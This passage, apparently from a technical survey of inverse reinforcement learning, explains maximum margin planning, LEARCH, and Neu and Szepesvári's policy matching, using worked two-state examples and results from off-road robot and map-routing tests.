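For a fixed policy, w·μ(π) + L(π) is a linear function of w with slope μ(π). The maximum of many such functions is convex, but it has a kink wherever the best policy changes, and it has no gradient there. The subgradient method, a generalisation of gradient descent, only needs a vector g with

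c(w′) ≥ c(w) + g·(w′ − w) for every w′.

The slope of the policy that attains the maximum at w has this property, since the maximum is at least as large as that policy's score everywhere else. Writing πᵢ* for the best loss-augmented plan on map i gives

g = (1/n) Σ [μ(πᵢ*) − μₑ,ᵢ] + λw.

Apart from λw, this is the features of the best loss-augmented plan minus the features of the demonstration. The learner starts with w = 0 and repeats these steps for a set number of rounds:

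1. On each map, compute the reward w·φ + ℓ and find the best plan for it.
2. Add up the features along each plan, subtract those of the demonstration, average over the maps and add λw. The result is g.
3. Replace w by w − αg, where α is a step size chosen in advance.
4. If the planner restricts the costs, move w to a nearby point that respects the restriction.

One call to the planner per map is enough because that call finds the most violated constraint. If several plans tie, any of them gives a valid subgradient. The learner uses only the planner's output, so the planner can be A*, which finds the cheapest path on a graph using an estimate of the remaining cost. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) restates the method with Dijkstra's algorithm as the planner. A* needs positive costs, which is the usual reason for step 4. If no feature is negative, the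 learner can set every weight with the wrong sign to zero.

The weights w accumulate the gaps from round to round, so they still define a usable reward at the end. In Abbeel and Ng's projection method, by contrast, the weights go to zero once the learner matches the expert.

### Why the loss is present only during training

*Learning to Search* (Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell, 2009), a longer account of the method, compares the loss to a handicap. Adding the loss to the reward makes every departure from the demonstration look better than it is. If the demonstration is still the best plan with the loss added, it is the best by a margin once the loss is removed. The learner has to remove the loss when planning on a new map, because there is no demonstration from which to compute it.

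In the two-state example, every policy has value 0 at w = (0, 0). Without the loss, a planner could return the expert's policy, which would make g zero and end learning at the degenerate reward. With the loss, always going to s1 scores 2, more than any other policy, so g is (2, 0) − (1, 1) = (1, −1). If λ is small enough to ignore, a step of size 0.5 gives the weights (−0.5, 0.5). The steady expert is already optimal under these weights, but with the loss, the policy that always goes to s1 still scores −1 + 2 = 1, against 0 for the expert. The learner therefore takes another step, to (−1, 1), where all policies score 0 with the loss included.

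### Convergence and regret

A subgradient step can make the objective worse, because the learner fixes the step sizes in advance and does not check whether each step helps. The convergence theorem of 2006 covers a constant step size α of at most 1/λ. If no subgradient near the minimum w* is longer than G, then after t steps

‖w − w*‖² ≤ (1 − αλ)ᵗ‖w₀ − w*‖² + αG²/λ.

The first term shrinks by a fixed factor per step, but the second never shrinks, so the learner quickly gets close to the minimum but may not reach it. With step sizes that decrease as 1/t, the learner converges to the minimum, but more slowly.

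In the two-state example, G is about 1.41. With λ = 0.1 and α = 0.01, the theorem bounds the long-run distance from (−1, 1) by about 0.45. The actual run, starting from zero, reaches (−1, 1) after 106 steps and then stays within 0.013 of it.

The other theorem covers a robot that learns as it goes. Maps arrive one at a time, and on each the learner plans a path, then sees the expert's path and updates its weights. Suppose that the features in each state form a vector of length at most 1, and that some w* satisfies every margin constraint without slack. With a step size of 1/(λi) on the i-th map, the total loss over n maps is at most

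(1/λ)(1 + ln n) + nλ‖w*‖².

The best λ makes this 2‖w*‖√(n(1 + ln n)). The paper prints half this amount, which does not affect the rate of growth. For weights w* of length 10, the bound on the average loss per map is 0.64 after 10,000 maps and 0.08 after a million. The learner has to know n and ‖w*‖ in advance to choose this λ. Ratliff and colleagues add that the bound would be much weaker, and would grow with the size of the maps, if the margin did not scale with the loss.

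*(Online) Subgradient Methods for Structured Prediction* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2007) dropped the assumption that perfect weights exist, which is a strong one for human demonstrations. Its bound adds a term for the total slack that the best fixed weights would need, so the learner does almost as well as that slack allows. The paper also bounded the expected loss on a new map when all the maps are drawn independently from the same source. This second bound applies to the average of the weight vectors from all rounds and does not depend on how many decisions a path contains.

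On large problems, a learner may have to use an approximate planner. The 2007 paper shows that a planner whose score is always close to the best gives an approximate subgradient, and that a learner can tolerate approximate subgradients. But the two results define the approximation differently, as the paper acknowledges, so together they do not guarantee that approximate planning works.

### Satellite images and laser maps

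In 2006, Ratliff and colleagues tested the method on maps divided into square cells, where a path can move from each cell to any of its eight neighbours. They used A* as the planner and squared the slack.

In the first test in *Maximum Margin Planning (MMP)*, Ratliff, Bagnell and colleagues used a colour satellite image. The features were five colour classes and blurred copies of them, which encode what lies nearby. One demonstration followed a road. They describe a second as leaving the road quickly and approaching the goal under the cover of trees. The learner trained on one demonstration at a time and then planned in a different region. It followed roads after the first and kept to the trees after the second. The features and the planner were the same, so the difference in behaviour came from the weights. The results are shown as pictures of a few paths, with no measured error.

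The second test used laser readings from a helicopter, with features for elevation, reflectance, colour and the local shape of the ground. In regions outside the training set, the learned paths often matched the expert's. Where they differed, they still avoided buildings and grass and kept to roads. The paths the planner found with the loss included were generally worse than the final ones, as expected if the loss acts as a handicap.

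Ratliff and colleagues compared these results with two alternatives. One was a classifier that predicted the next move from the features of the current cell and the distance and direction to the goal. It was right 70–85% of the time, but its paths matched the demonstrations poorly. Even at 85% accuracy, if errors were independent, it would get ten moves in a row right only about 20% of the time. Maximum margin planning avoids this problem because the planner always returns a complete path to the goal.

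The other alternative learned costs from labels. A trainer marked regions as low, medium or high cost, and a regression extended the labels to the rest of the map. The trainer knew how the planner worked, could revise the labels after seeing the results, and had already seen the cost maps that maximum margin planning produced. The costs looked right, but the paths were significantly worse. Costs in the correct order can still produce bad paths because the planner's choice also depends on their ratios. If grass costs twice as much as road, a detour by road is worthwhile only when it is less than twice as long as the route over grass.

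A plot of the loss on held-out data supports this comparison, as the classifier's loss was much larger than that of either method. This plot is the only quantitative result for maximum margin planning itself. The tests therefore show that the method can learn recognisable preferences from few demonstrations, but they give little evidence of how often it succeeds. Later versions with non-linear costs provided stronger evidence from field robots.

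### Imitating behaviour without modelling the expert

Ratliff and colleagues liken feature matching to generative learning, which models how the data were produced, and their own method to discriminative learning, which fits only the prediction the user needs. A generative spam filter, for instance, would model how people write spam and ordinary mail, while a discriminative one would only learn a boundary between them.

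"Maximum Margin Planning" argues that matching an expert's feature expectations makes sense if the expert acts almost optimally in the MDP and the learner can nearly match the features. Under these strong assumptions, Abbeel and Ng's guarantee holds for every linear reward at once. Maximum margin planning makes no assumption about whether the expert has a reward. It uses the MDP only to define the set of possible paths, and it aims for a path with low loss.

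The contrast is a little unfair to Abbeel and Ng, whose guarantee does not require an optimal expert. But *Learning to Search* objects that their method may return a mixture of policies, and that mixtures with the same feature totals can behave very differently. A planner with learned costs instead returns a single path.

The discriminative approach also has a drawback, because a small loss does not imply a small difference in value. The loss measures distance from the demonstration, not harm. A path that differs from the expert's in a single cell has a loss of 1 under the simple cell count, whether the cell contains grass or a ditch. Either the designer has to know about the ditch and give it a higher loss, or the demonstrations have to show that the expert avoids such cells.

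### Demonstrations that no reward explains

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) object to the margin because there may be no single reward that makes the demonstrations both optimal and much better than the alternatives. They expect this to happen often, either because people act imperfectly or because the planner's model leaves out something the expert took into account.

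Slack lets the program violate constraints it cannot satisfy, so it can still find an informative reward when the expert is suboptimal. Gammelli and colleagues see this as an advantage over apprenticeship learning, which may return only the zero reward in that case.

The alternating expert in the two-state example tests this reply. Measured against that expert, always going to s2 has a loss of 1 and always going to s1 has a loss of 2. The constraints are

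(w1 − w2)/3 ≥ 1 and ⅔(w2 − w1) ≥ 2,

so w2 − w1 would have to be at most −3 and at least 3. With a large C, the program settles on (−0.5, 0.5) and a slack of 4/3. The reward is no longer degenerate, but its best plan goes to s2 and stays there, which the expert never does. Among the plans that unequal weights can produce, this one has the lower loss. Slack has thus turned an impossible problem into a solvable one without making the expert's behaviour reproducible.

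Slack can absorb small errors when most demonstrations are nearly optimal, but *Learning to Search* acknowledges that it works less well when many are far from optimal. Suppose an expert steers well clear of an obstacle and takes 12 steps over uniform ground when 10 would be enough. If each step costs c, the demonstration costs 2c more than the shortest path, so no positive c makes it optimal. The learner can reduce the gap only by lowering c towards zero. Every such demonstration therefore pushes costs down, including costs that must stay high to explain better demonstrations.

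Squaring the slack, as Ratliff and colleagues did in 2006, makes this worse because each demonstration then influences the weights in proportion to its shortfall, so the demonstrations that fit worst have the most influence. With unsquared slack, a demonstration's influence depends only on the difference in features.

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS records of taxi trips around Pittsburgh, using a road network with more than 300,000 segments. They described routes by 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of turns of each kind, and predicted the routes of 7,403 trips outside the training set, given each trip's start and destination. On average, maximum margin planning matched the driver's actual route for 75.3% of the distance. A rule that always chose the fastest route matched 72.4%, and their maximum entropy method, which gives every route a probability,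 matched 78.8%. These results fit the objection, but they do not show that the treatment of imperfect drivers caused the difference between the two learning methods, which also differ in other ways.

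## Non-linear costs and imperfect demonstrations: off-road robots and map routing

Maximum margin planning gives each cell of a map a cost that is a weighted sum of its features, which cannot express every preference. Suppose a vehicle can cross slopes and mud but gets stuck on muddy slopes. If slope and mud each add 1 to a cell's cost, a muddy slope adds only 2, which is too little to reflect the danger. An engineer can add a feature for muddy slopes, but Ratliff and colleagues say that designing good enough features can be one of the hardest and slowest parts of building a robot. Two extensions of the method learn non-linear costs instead. Both still include the loss when planning during training, but they change how the learner updates the cost.

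### Adding features by boosting

*Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning* (Bagnell, Chestnutt and colleagues, 2006) introduced an extension called MMPBoost. Boosting builds an accurate function by adding up simple ones, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. In MMPBoost, the errors are the places where the planner's path and the expert's differ. The learner trains a simple classifier or regressor to distinguish the terrain on the two paths, adds its output to the list of features, and refits the linear weights. For instance, a small decision tree could supply the missing feature for muddy slopes. The paper applied the method to outdoor vehicles and walking robots.

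MMPBoost reruns the linear method in every round. This keeps the costs positive, as planners such as A* require, but makes the algorithm slow and awkward to implement. Ratliff and colleagues found that their later method, LEARCH ("learning to search"), was simpler, converged faster and tended to reach better solutions.

### How LEARCH updates the cost

LEARCH adjusts the cost function as a whole. Raising the cost of one kind of terrain raises a path's cost in proportion to the number of cells of that terrain it crosses. To lower the demonstration's cost relative to the planner's path, the learner should therefore raise the cost of terrain that the planner's path crosses more often than the expert's, and lower the cost of terrain that the expert's path crosses more often. Changing the cost only for the exact feature vectors on the two paths would teach the learner nothing about other terrain,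 so it fits a regressor to extend the changes to cells with similar features.

The learner starts with a cost of 1 everywhere and repeats these steps:

1. On each map, subtract the loss from the costs and find the cheapest path.
2. Mark each feature vector on the planner's path +1 and each one on the demonstrated path −1. Add up the marks, so that terrain common to both paths cancels out.
3. Fit a regressor h to the signs of these totals, weighted by their size.
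4. Multiply the cost of every cell by exp(αh(f)), where f is the cell's feature vector and α is a small step size.

In the two-state example, both states start with a cost of 1. As before, each move to s1 has a loss of 1, so always going to s1 has a loss-augmented cost of 2 − 2 = 0, compared with 2 for the steady expert. The planner therefore always goes to s1, and the totals are +1 for s1 and −1 for s2. If the regressor can treat the states separately, small steps move the costs along the curve (eᵃ, e⁻ᵃ), with a growing from 0. The expert's policy reaches the lowest loss-augmented cost when the two states' costs differ by 2, at about (2.41, 0.41). The corresponding rewards are (−2.41, −0.41), which is the linear method's answer of (−1, 1) with 1.41 subtracted from both states.

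Running fewer rounds limits how complicated the cost can become, so the learner uses early stopping instead of a penalty on large weights.

### What the exponential changes

An exponential is always positive, so repeatedly lowering a cell's cost only brings it closer to zero. The linear method of 2006 had to move its weights back whenever a cost became too low. Even with an exponential cost, subtracting the loss during training can produce a negative number. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* lists a fixed bias slightly larger than the margin among its settings for this method, presumably to prevent that.

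The exponential also makes it easy to represent a wide range of costs, since adding 5 to the logarithm of a cell's cost multiplies the cost by about 150. Ratliff and colleagues tested this with a satellite image whose only features were blurred copies of its grey levels. The linear method found costs so similar that the planner took the shortest path. With the exponential of a linear function, the learner reproduced the expert's behaviour in a new region after six rounds. It also had a lower loss than the linear method on held-out paths in a more realistic test with colour and texture features.

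The objective is convex in the cost function because it is still a maximum of linear functions, but it need not be convex in the parameters inside the exponential. In the two-state example, the expert's shortfall is 2 − (eᵃ − e⁻ᵃ) until it reaches zero, and this curve bends downwards when a is positive, so it is not convex. This causes no problem here because the shortfall keeps falling as a increases. Ratliff and colleagues prove that a small enough step always lowers the objective if the learner can follow the gradient exactly. They left the theory for regressors, which only approximate the gradient, to later work.

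The choice of regressor determines the form of the cost. If every h is linear, their sum is linear too, and the final cost is quick to compute. Fitting h by least squares also removes the sensitivity to feature scaling that Neu and Szepesvári pointed out in margin methods. Measuring a feature in centimetres instead of metres multiplies its values by 100, but the fitted weight becomes 100 times smaller, so h changes the cost by the same amount.

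Neural networks and regression trees can represent more complex costs than linear regressors, but in Ratliff and colleagues' tests on overhead images they often overfit the training paths. The best results came from using linear regressors until progress stopped, then fitting one small tree and adding its output as a new feature. The final costs were mostly linear with a few special cases, much like the costs engineers had written by hand.

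### Footsteps and grasps

Ratliff and colleagues first tested LEARCH with neural networks on two problems in which the planner only has to pick the lowest-cost item from a list. In one, a four-legged robot chose its next foothold from 961 positions ahead of the foot. The features described the ground under the foot, how far the robot had to stretch and how stable it would be after the step. An operator demonstrated by steering the robot across rocky terrain. The learned costs reproduced the operator's preference for cracks that held the feet firmly, and on flat ground they kept the steps within the robot's reach.

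The other problem was choosing among 2,496 ways for a three-fingered hand to grasp an object. A person demonstrated 23 grasps in simulation, and the learner predicted each one from the other 22. Ratliff and colleagues judged that the learner usually generalised well. They present both results as pictures without a success rate, so the tests show that the method can learn sensible choices but not how reliably.

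### Crusher and maps made from above

The largest field tests used Crusher, a six-wheeled vehicle that can cross ditches, boulders and dense vegetation. It had to travel safely and as fast as possible between waypoints 0.2 to 2 km apart (Bagnell, Bradley and colleagues, 2010, *Learning for Autonomous Navigation*).

Before a test, engineers prepared a cost map from satellite images and aerial laser scans. They used to classify the terrain and then choose a cost for each class by hand, which took one or two days per site. With LEARCH, a person instead drew example paths on the image, which took one or two hours. *High Performance Outdoor Navigation from Overhead Data using Imitation Learning* (Silver, Bagnell and Stentz, 2008) reported over 300 km of autonomous driving. A longer account, *Learning from Demonstration for Autonomous Navigation in Complex Unstructured Terrain* (Silver, Bagnell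 and Stentz, 2010), put the total for learned maps at over 600 km, not counting hundreds of kilometres of additional tests.

On a site of about 60 km², a team member who had not worked on the cost maps drew a separate set of test paths. The loss ranged from 0, for a path that matched the test path, to 1, for a path far from it. The average loss was 0.551 with the learned map and 0.675 with the engineered one.

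In a smaller comparison on 2 km², classifying the terrain and tuning the costs took an hour and gave a loss of 0.56, while drawing paths for LEARCH took 12 minutes and gave 0.43. When LEARCH used the same five terrain classes as the engineer, its loss was 0.52. Better costs for the classes therefore accounted for 0.04 of the improvement. The other 0.09 came from using the original features, which contain distinctions lost in the classification.

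Silver and colleagues also drove two courses with different maps. The onboard perception system scored the terrain the vehicle crossed, using its own costs, which engineers had tuned by hand.

| Course and map | Distance (km) | Average speed (m/s) | Total cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, learned | 6.63 | 2.59 | 11,108 | 23.6 |
| 1, engineered | 6.49 | 2.38 | 14,385 | 264.5 |
| 2, learned | 6.01 | 2.32 | 17,942 | 100.2 |
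| 2, engineered | 5.81 | 2.23 | 21,220 | 517.9 |
| 2, no map | 6.19 | 1.65 | 26,693 | 224.9 |

With the learned maps, Crusher drove slightly further but over easier ground, and the total cost was 23% lower on one course and 15% lower on the other. Silver and colleagues treated each stretch between waypoints as a separate trial and found the difference in average cost significant at the 5% level, and the difference in speed significant only at the 10% level. Each map had only one run per course, and the score depended on an engineered cost function, though not the one under test.

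### Demonstrations that no cost can make optimal

People often draw paths that are slightly too long, like the expert in the previous section who takes 12 steps over uniform ground when 10 would be enough. In each round, LEARCH marks that terrain 10 times for a higher cost and 12 times for a lower one, so its cost keeps falling.

Silver and colleagues fixed this by giving the two paths equal total weight. Dividing the planner's marks by 10 and the expert's by 12 makes them cancel, so the demonstration stops affecting the cost. In one grassland illustration, balancing raised the cost of grass by about 12%, enough for the planner to reproduce another demonstration it had previously missed.

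A comparison of human and planner demonstrations supports the explanation. Balanced weights did significantly better than plain weights when people drew the paths, which contained human errors, but the two performed about equally well when a planner with a known cost function generated them.

Ratliff and colleagues prove that the balanced update never points against the plain one if each path's counts are divided by their Euclidean length. Silver and colleagues claim the same for division by the total count, but this is not always true. Suppose the planner crosses three cells of grass and one of sand, while the expert crosses one cell of grass. The plain update is +2 for grass and +1 for sand, and the balanced update is −1/4 for grass and +1/4 for sand, so the balanced update points against the plain one. Ratliff and colleagues report that the two forms of division gave similar results in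 practice.

Smaller errors need a different remedy. If an expert passes a little too close to some trees, the learner assigns trees a low cost. Silver and colleagues had the learner replace each demonstration with the lowest-cost path inside a narrow corridor around it. In their example, this tripled the average cost of trees. A corridor that is too wide removes real information, so they chose the width by testing on held-out paths.

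The corridor makes the objective non-convex even in the cost function, because the learner chooses the demonstration as well as the costs. A single demonstration can then lead to a poor solution, but Silver and colleagues found that this stopped being a problem with more than a few demonstrations.

### Learning from the vehicle's own sensors

A satellite map is complete before the vehicle starts, but onboard sensors show only the nearby terrain, and their readings change as the vehicle moves. Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2009), in *Perceptual Interpretation for Autonomous Navigation through Dynamic Imitation Learning*, extended LEARCH to onboard sensor data. At each moment of a recorded drive, the learner reconstructs what the sensors had detected, plans a path from the vehicle's position to the goal, and compares the plan with what the driver did next. Only cells in view affect the update.

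This treats the driver's later behaviour as the plan the driver had at the time. The two can differ, as when a driver heads straight on, sees a dead end and turns back. The detour looks irrational if the learner has only the data that was visible before the driver turned back. Silver and colleagues therefore fitted a very flexible cost function to each drive and discarded the moments it still explained unusually badly. Removing about 10% of one drive reduced the loss on the rest of that drive and slightly reduced it on other drives.

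For Crusher, operators demonstrated about 3 km of driving by remote control, which took a few hours. The learned cost function replaced a hand-tuned one that had gone through 145 structural changes and more than 300 parameter changes over three years.

Silver and colleagues then compared four cost functions over more than 150 km, with 295 trials each. They trained one with Crusher's global planner, which ignores how sharply the vehicle can turn, and two with the local planner, which steers it. For one of these two, they first replaced each demonstration with the most similar manoeuvre the local planner could produce. The stops in the table are safety stops, calculated from the reported averages.

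| Cost function | Speed (m/s) | Direction switches per metre | Safety stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered | 3.24 | 0.107 | 8 |
| Learned with the global planner | 3.34 | 0.081 | 16 |
| Learned with the local planner | 3.28 | 0.100 | 10 |
| Local planner, adjusted demonstrations | 3.39 | 0.082 | 9 |

The costs learned with the global planner doubled the number of safety stops, a statistically significant increase. A small penalty is enough to make a planner that can turn freely go around an obstacle, but a planner with a limited turning circle has to make a longer detour, so it needs a larger penalty. Costs that worked for one planner were therefore dangerous with another, even though the terrain and the expert were the same.

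Crusher was significantly faster with adjusted demonstrations than with the engineered costs, and it switched direction less often. The difference of one safety stop was not significant, but with so few stops the test could have missed a moderate change in risk. Silver and colleagues describe the result as a slight improvement for far less human work.

All these costs depended only on the terrain. *Learning Autonomous Driving Styles and Maneuvers from Expert Demonstration* (Silver, Bagnell and Stentz, 2012) extended the approach to preferences about manoeuvres. In simulation and on a real vehicle, the approach again performed better than hand tuning and needed less of the expert's time.

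### Routing on a worldwide road network

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* compared margin planning with probabilistic methods on a much larger problem, recommending the route that a traveller would choose. The road network has 200 million states, one for each road segment, and the actions are turns. The training data were 110 million trips by users of the navigation app, with another 10 million for validation.

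The study's own method, receding horizon inverse planning (RHIP), assumes that travellers choose at random, with a preference for better routes, for the first H steps and then follow the best route to the destination. Different values of H give earlier methods:

- With H = 0, every step follows the best route, and adding the margin to the reward gives maximum margin planning.
- With H = 1, only the next turn is random, as in Bayesian IRL, where travellers follow a Boltzmann policy.
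- With unlimited H, the method becomes maximum entropy IRL.

When H = 0, RHIP compares each step of a demonstrated trip, followed by the best route from there, with the best route from the point before that step. When it adds up these comparisons along the trip, the best routes from all the intermediate points cancel. This leaves the demonstrated trip minus the best route from the start, which is the margin update used in maximum margin planning.

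The study tested several kinds of reward. One was linear in road features such as predicted travel time, distance and surface. Another was a small neural network. Unlike LEARCH, which adds a new regressor in every round, the network keeps one set of parameters and adjusts them by backpropagation, using the difference between the two routes as the signal. A third gave every road segment its own adjustable reward. The table shows how often the best route under each learned reward exactly matched the driver's route in nine metropolitan areas.

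| Method | Linear | Neural network | One reward per segment | Network and per-segment rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin planning | 42.4% | 42.4% | 48.5% | 46.8% |
| Bayesian IRL | 45.2% | 46.2% | 49.0% | 49.9% |
| Maximum entropy | 45.2% | 45.4% | 49.2% | 50.1% |
| RHIP | 45.5% | 46.3% | 49.3% | 50.3% |

For comparison, the fastest route matched 40.3% of trips, and a version with hand-tuned penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads matched 42.7%. All the learned rewards started from this hand-tuned version, so margin planning with road features alone did slightly worse than its starting point. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, margin planning with the linear reward matched 46.9%, compared with 44.8% for the hand-tuned version.

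Margin planning scored lowest with every kind of reward. With about 360,000 test trips, its gaps to the other methods are too large to be chance, whereas RHIP's lead over the next-best method is only 0.2 percentage points (p = 0.051). The study attributes margin planning's low scores to its lack of robustness to noise in real data, which agrees with Ziebart and colleagues' objection. But the study's margin baseline uses the plain difference between the two routes, without the balanced weights or corridors that helped on Crusher, so the comparison does not test a margin method with those corrections.

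For driving routes, using a neural network made no difference to margin planning's score, but learning a separate reward for each road segment raised it by six points. Some of these rewards correct mistakes in the map. In Nottingham, the map data marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, and the learned reward made the road attractive to the planner again. Unlike feature weights, corrections like this cannot transfer to a new road.

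Margin planning needs only one run of a shortest-path algorithm per trip, while maximum entropy IRL repeatedly updates values across the network. The maximum entropy loss can also become infinite when rewards are too close to zero, a problem that margin planning and finite-horizon RHIP avoid. RHIP gave the best routes at horizon H = 10 and trained 70% faster than maximum entropy IRL. Its worldwide version took 1.4 years of GPU time and matched 49.6% of drivers' routes, against 42.8% for the hand-tuned penalties. The study did not train a worldwide margin model.

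## Neu and Szepesvári's policy matching (2007): comparing action distributions

Policy matching compares the choices that the expert and the learner make in each state, whereas maximum margin planning and its successors compare whole paths. In *Apprenticeship Learning Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, Neu and Szepesvári (2007) aimed to combine two ways of learning from demonstrations. A direct method fits a policy to the recorded actions, as a classifier would, but has little data for states that the expert avoids. An indirect method infers a reward and plans with it, which covers those states too, but its result can depend heavily on the features. Policy matching measures error as a direct method does, but considers only policies that come from planning with some reward.

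### The objective

The learner minimises

J(w) = Σ n(s) (π_w(a|s) − πₑ(a|s))²,

where the sum runs over all states and actions. Here n(s) is the share of recorded steps that the expert spends in state s, πₑ(a|s) is the share of those steps on which the expert takes action a, and π_w(a|s) is the learner's probability of taking a. A state that the expert never visits has n(s) = 0, so the learner's behaviour there depends entirely on the reward it fitted elsewhere.

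The learner follows a Boltzmann policy, whose smoothly changing probabilities allow it to use gradients:

π_w(a|s) = exp(βQ*(s,a)) / Σ exp(βQ*(s,b)),

where the sum runs over the actions b available in s. Q*(s,a) is the action value under the reward w·φ when the agent acts optimally after taking a.

### Why surveys group it with margin methods

The method reduces the difference between the learner's action probabilities and the expert's, and does not try to produce a large lead for the expert's action. If the expert takes an action 90% of the time, J is smallest when the learner also takes it 90% of the time. A reward that gives the action a bigger lead fits worse.

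Arora and Doshi define maximum-margin methods as those that make the demonstrated policy look better than the alternatives by a margin. But they include policy matching, which compares action probabilities instead of values, as an alternative to Abbeel and Ng's projection method. *Towards Sample-Efficiency and Generalization of Transfer and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also uses the label loosely. It lists apprenticeship learning under margin optimisation, although it says the aim is to bring the learner's feature expectations within ε of the expert's.

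In a separate table, Arora and Doshi compare methods by the quantity they minimise. They list policy matching, along with structured classification and maximum-likelihood IRL, as minimising the difference in action selection at demonstrated states.

### The gradient

To reduce J, the learner needs the derivative of each action probability with respect to the weights. By the chain rule, this is

∂π_w(a|s)/∂w = βπ_w(a|s) [ψ(s,a) − Σ π_w(b|s) ψ(s,b)],

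where ψ(s,a) is the derivative of Q*(s,a), a vector with one entry per feature. Raising a weight makes an action more likely if the action's value rises by more than the average for that state.

Finding ψ looks difficult because a change in the weights can also change the optimal policy. For small changes, however, this indirect effect disappears. As with the subgradient in maximum margin planning, Q* is a maximum of linear functions of the weights, one for each policy, so its slope is that of the policy that attains the maximum. This gives

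ψ(s,a) = φ(s) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) ψ(s′,a*(s′)),

where a*(s′) is an optimal action in s′. The solution is the optimal policy's successor features, which the learner can compute by evaluating that policy on one feature at a time.

Q* may have no derivative at weights for which several policies tie. Neu and Szepesvári prove that Q* still has a derivative at almost all weights, using Rademacher's theorem, which applies because Q* never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in the weights.

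The learner repeats these steps:

1. Solve the MDP for the reward w·φ to find Q*.
2. Evaluate the optimal policy on each feature to find ψ.
3. Compute the Boltzmann policy and the gradient of J.
4. Move w a small step against the gradient.

Like Abbeel and Ng's learner, this one must solve a planning problem in every round, which Neu and Szepesvári call a significant barrier to using the method. They suggest running the planner and the weight updates side by side, since a small change in the weights changes the planner's solution only slightly.

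### The two-state example

Suppose the expert goes to s2 with probability 0.9 from either state, and let the rewards be (−c, c) with c above 0. An agent that always goes to s2 is then optimal, which makes s1 worth 0 and s2 worth 2c. In s1, the action values are 0 for going to s2 and −c for staying. In s2, they are 2c for staying and c for going to s1. Going to s2 leads by c in both states, so the learner does so with probability

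p = 1/(1 + e^(−βc)).

Setting p to 0.9 gives e^(βc) = 9, so βc = ln 9, or about 2.2. With β = 1 the rewards are (−2.2, 2.2), and with β = 10 they are (−0.22, 0.22). The demonstration determines only the product of β and c, because a careful expert with weak preferences can behave the same way as a careless one with strong preferences.

The earlier methods use this expert's behaviour mainly to decide which state has the higher reward. Policy matching also infers how much higher it is, assuming that the expert's occasional moves to s1 follow the Boltzmann formula.

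The steady expert, who always goes to s2, has no best-fitting reward. The objective is J = 2(1 − p)², and p is below 1 for every finite c, so a larger c always fits better. J is 0.02 at βc = ln 9 and 0.0002 at βc = ln 99. In this case the learner does enlarge the expert's lead, and it keeps doing so without limit unless the objective penalizes large weights.

Policy matching fits the alternating expert poorly. Going to s2 has the same lead in both states, so the learner must choose it with the same probability p in both, while the expert chooses it with probability 1 in s1 and 0 in s2. The best compromise is p = 0.5, which gives c = 0, a degenerate reward. The learner then moves at random, and its feature expectations are (3/2, 1/2). The expert's are (4/3, 2/3), which Abbeel and Ng's mixture policy matches exactly.

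When the expert has a consistent preference, the method avoids the zero reward without any special constraint. Equal rewards make all actions equally likely, which is a bad match for an expert who nearly always goes to s2.

J can have several local minima. In *Training Parsers by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2009), Neu and Szepesvári describe the problem as convex only if the expert is deterministic and visits every state, in which case an equivalent quadratic program exists. They presumably mean that the quadratic program is convex, since J itself is not. For the steady expert, J curves downwards when βc is below −ln 2.

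### Natural gradients

An ordinary gradient step depends on how the features express the reward. If the designer multiplies the feature for s2 by 100, a given change in its weight has 100 times the effect on the reward. The gradient for that weight is also 100 times larger, so one step changes the reward of s2 10,000 times as much. The same policies are available, but the learner takes a different path through them and may never converge.

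Many weight vectors also give the same or nearly the same policy. When a policy is almost deterministic, even a large change in the weights barely affects it, so the gradient is close to zero. A learner that starts with the wrong preferences can spend many rounds on such a plateau.

Natural gradients, which Amari developed in the 1990s, measure the length of a step by how much it changes the policy. Write h′ for the matrix of derivatives of all the action probabilities with respect to the weights. A small change Δ in the weights changes the probabilities by about h′Δ, and the squared length of that change is ΔᵀGΔ, where G = h′ᵀh′. Among all steps that change the policy by a given small amount, the one that reduces J fastest is in the direction

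−G†∇J.

G† is the Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse of G. It replaces the ordinary inverse, which does not exist when some changes to the rewards, such as raising both equally, leave the policy unchanged.

In the two-state example with β = 1, suppose the learner starts with rewards (3, −3) and goes to s2 5% of the time, while the expert goes there 90% of the time. With a step size of 0.01, an ordinary gradient step raises c by 0.0008, while a natural gradient step raises it by 0.19. The natural step closes about 1% of the gap between the two probabilities, and would do so from other starting points too as long as the step is small. But where the policy is nearly deterministic, the same calculation gives a very large change in the weights, and the approximation behind it is no longer accurate.

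A learner that follows natural gradients in infinitely small steps passes through the same sequence of policies however the designer scales or combines the features.

### Feature scales and the guarantee of 2004

Neu and Szepesvári developed the method after noticing that Abbeel and Ng's guarantee depends on the scale of the features. The guarantee bounds the learner's loss of value by its matching gap. Suppose the true weights are (0.71, 0.71), the expert's feature expectations are (0, 1), and the learner's are (−0.1, 1). The matching gap is 0.1, and the learner earns 0.64, which is 90% of the expert's 0.71.

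Now multiply the first feature by 100 in the true reward and keep the weights the same. The expert still earns 0.71, but the learner earns 0.71·(−10 + 1), or about −6.4. In general, if the scale factors are λ₁ and λ₂, the expert's second total is m and the gap is ε, the learner earns

1 − (λ₁/λ₂)·ε/m

times as much as the expert. This ratio has no lower limit as λ₁/λ₂ grows. (The paper prints 0 for the learner's second total, but its calculation requires the same total as the expert's.)

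The example is consistent with Abbeel and Ng's theorem, which assumes that the true weights have a length of at most 1 in the features the learner uses. In the original features, the rescaled reward has weights of about (71, 0.71). Their length times the gap of 0.1 gives a maximum loss of about 7.1, and the learner loses that full amount. If the learner had used the rescaled features, its matching gap would have been 10 and it would have kept searching. The theorem also bounds only the difference between the two values and does not bound their ratio.

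The example shows that a small matching gap doesn't guarantee that the learner performs well. A designer who doesn't know the rough size of the true weights cannot tell whether a gap of 0.1 is small. An exact match avoids this problem, because a gap of zero is zero on every scale, but a learner with a limited number of recordings can rarely achieve one.

Policy matching compares probabilities, which have no units, so rescaling the features doesn't change which policy fits best. This holds only if the weights are unrestricted. In some of their later tests, Neu and Szepesvári penalized the length of the weight vector, which makes the scale of the features matter again.

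### Tests on a grid and a sailing lake

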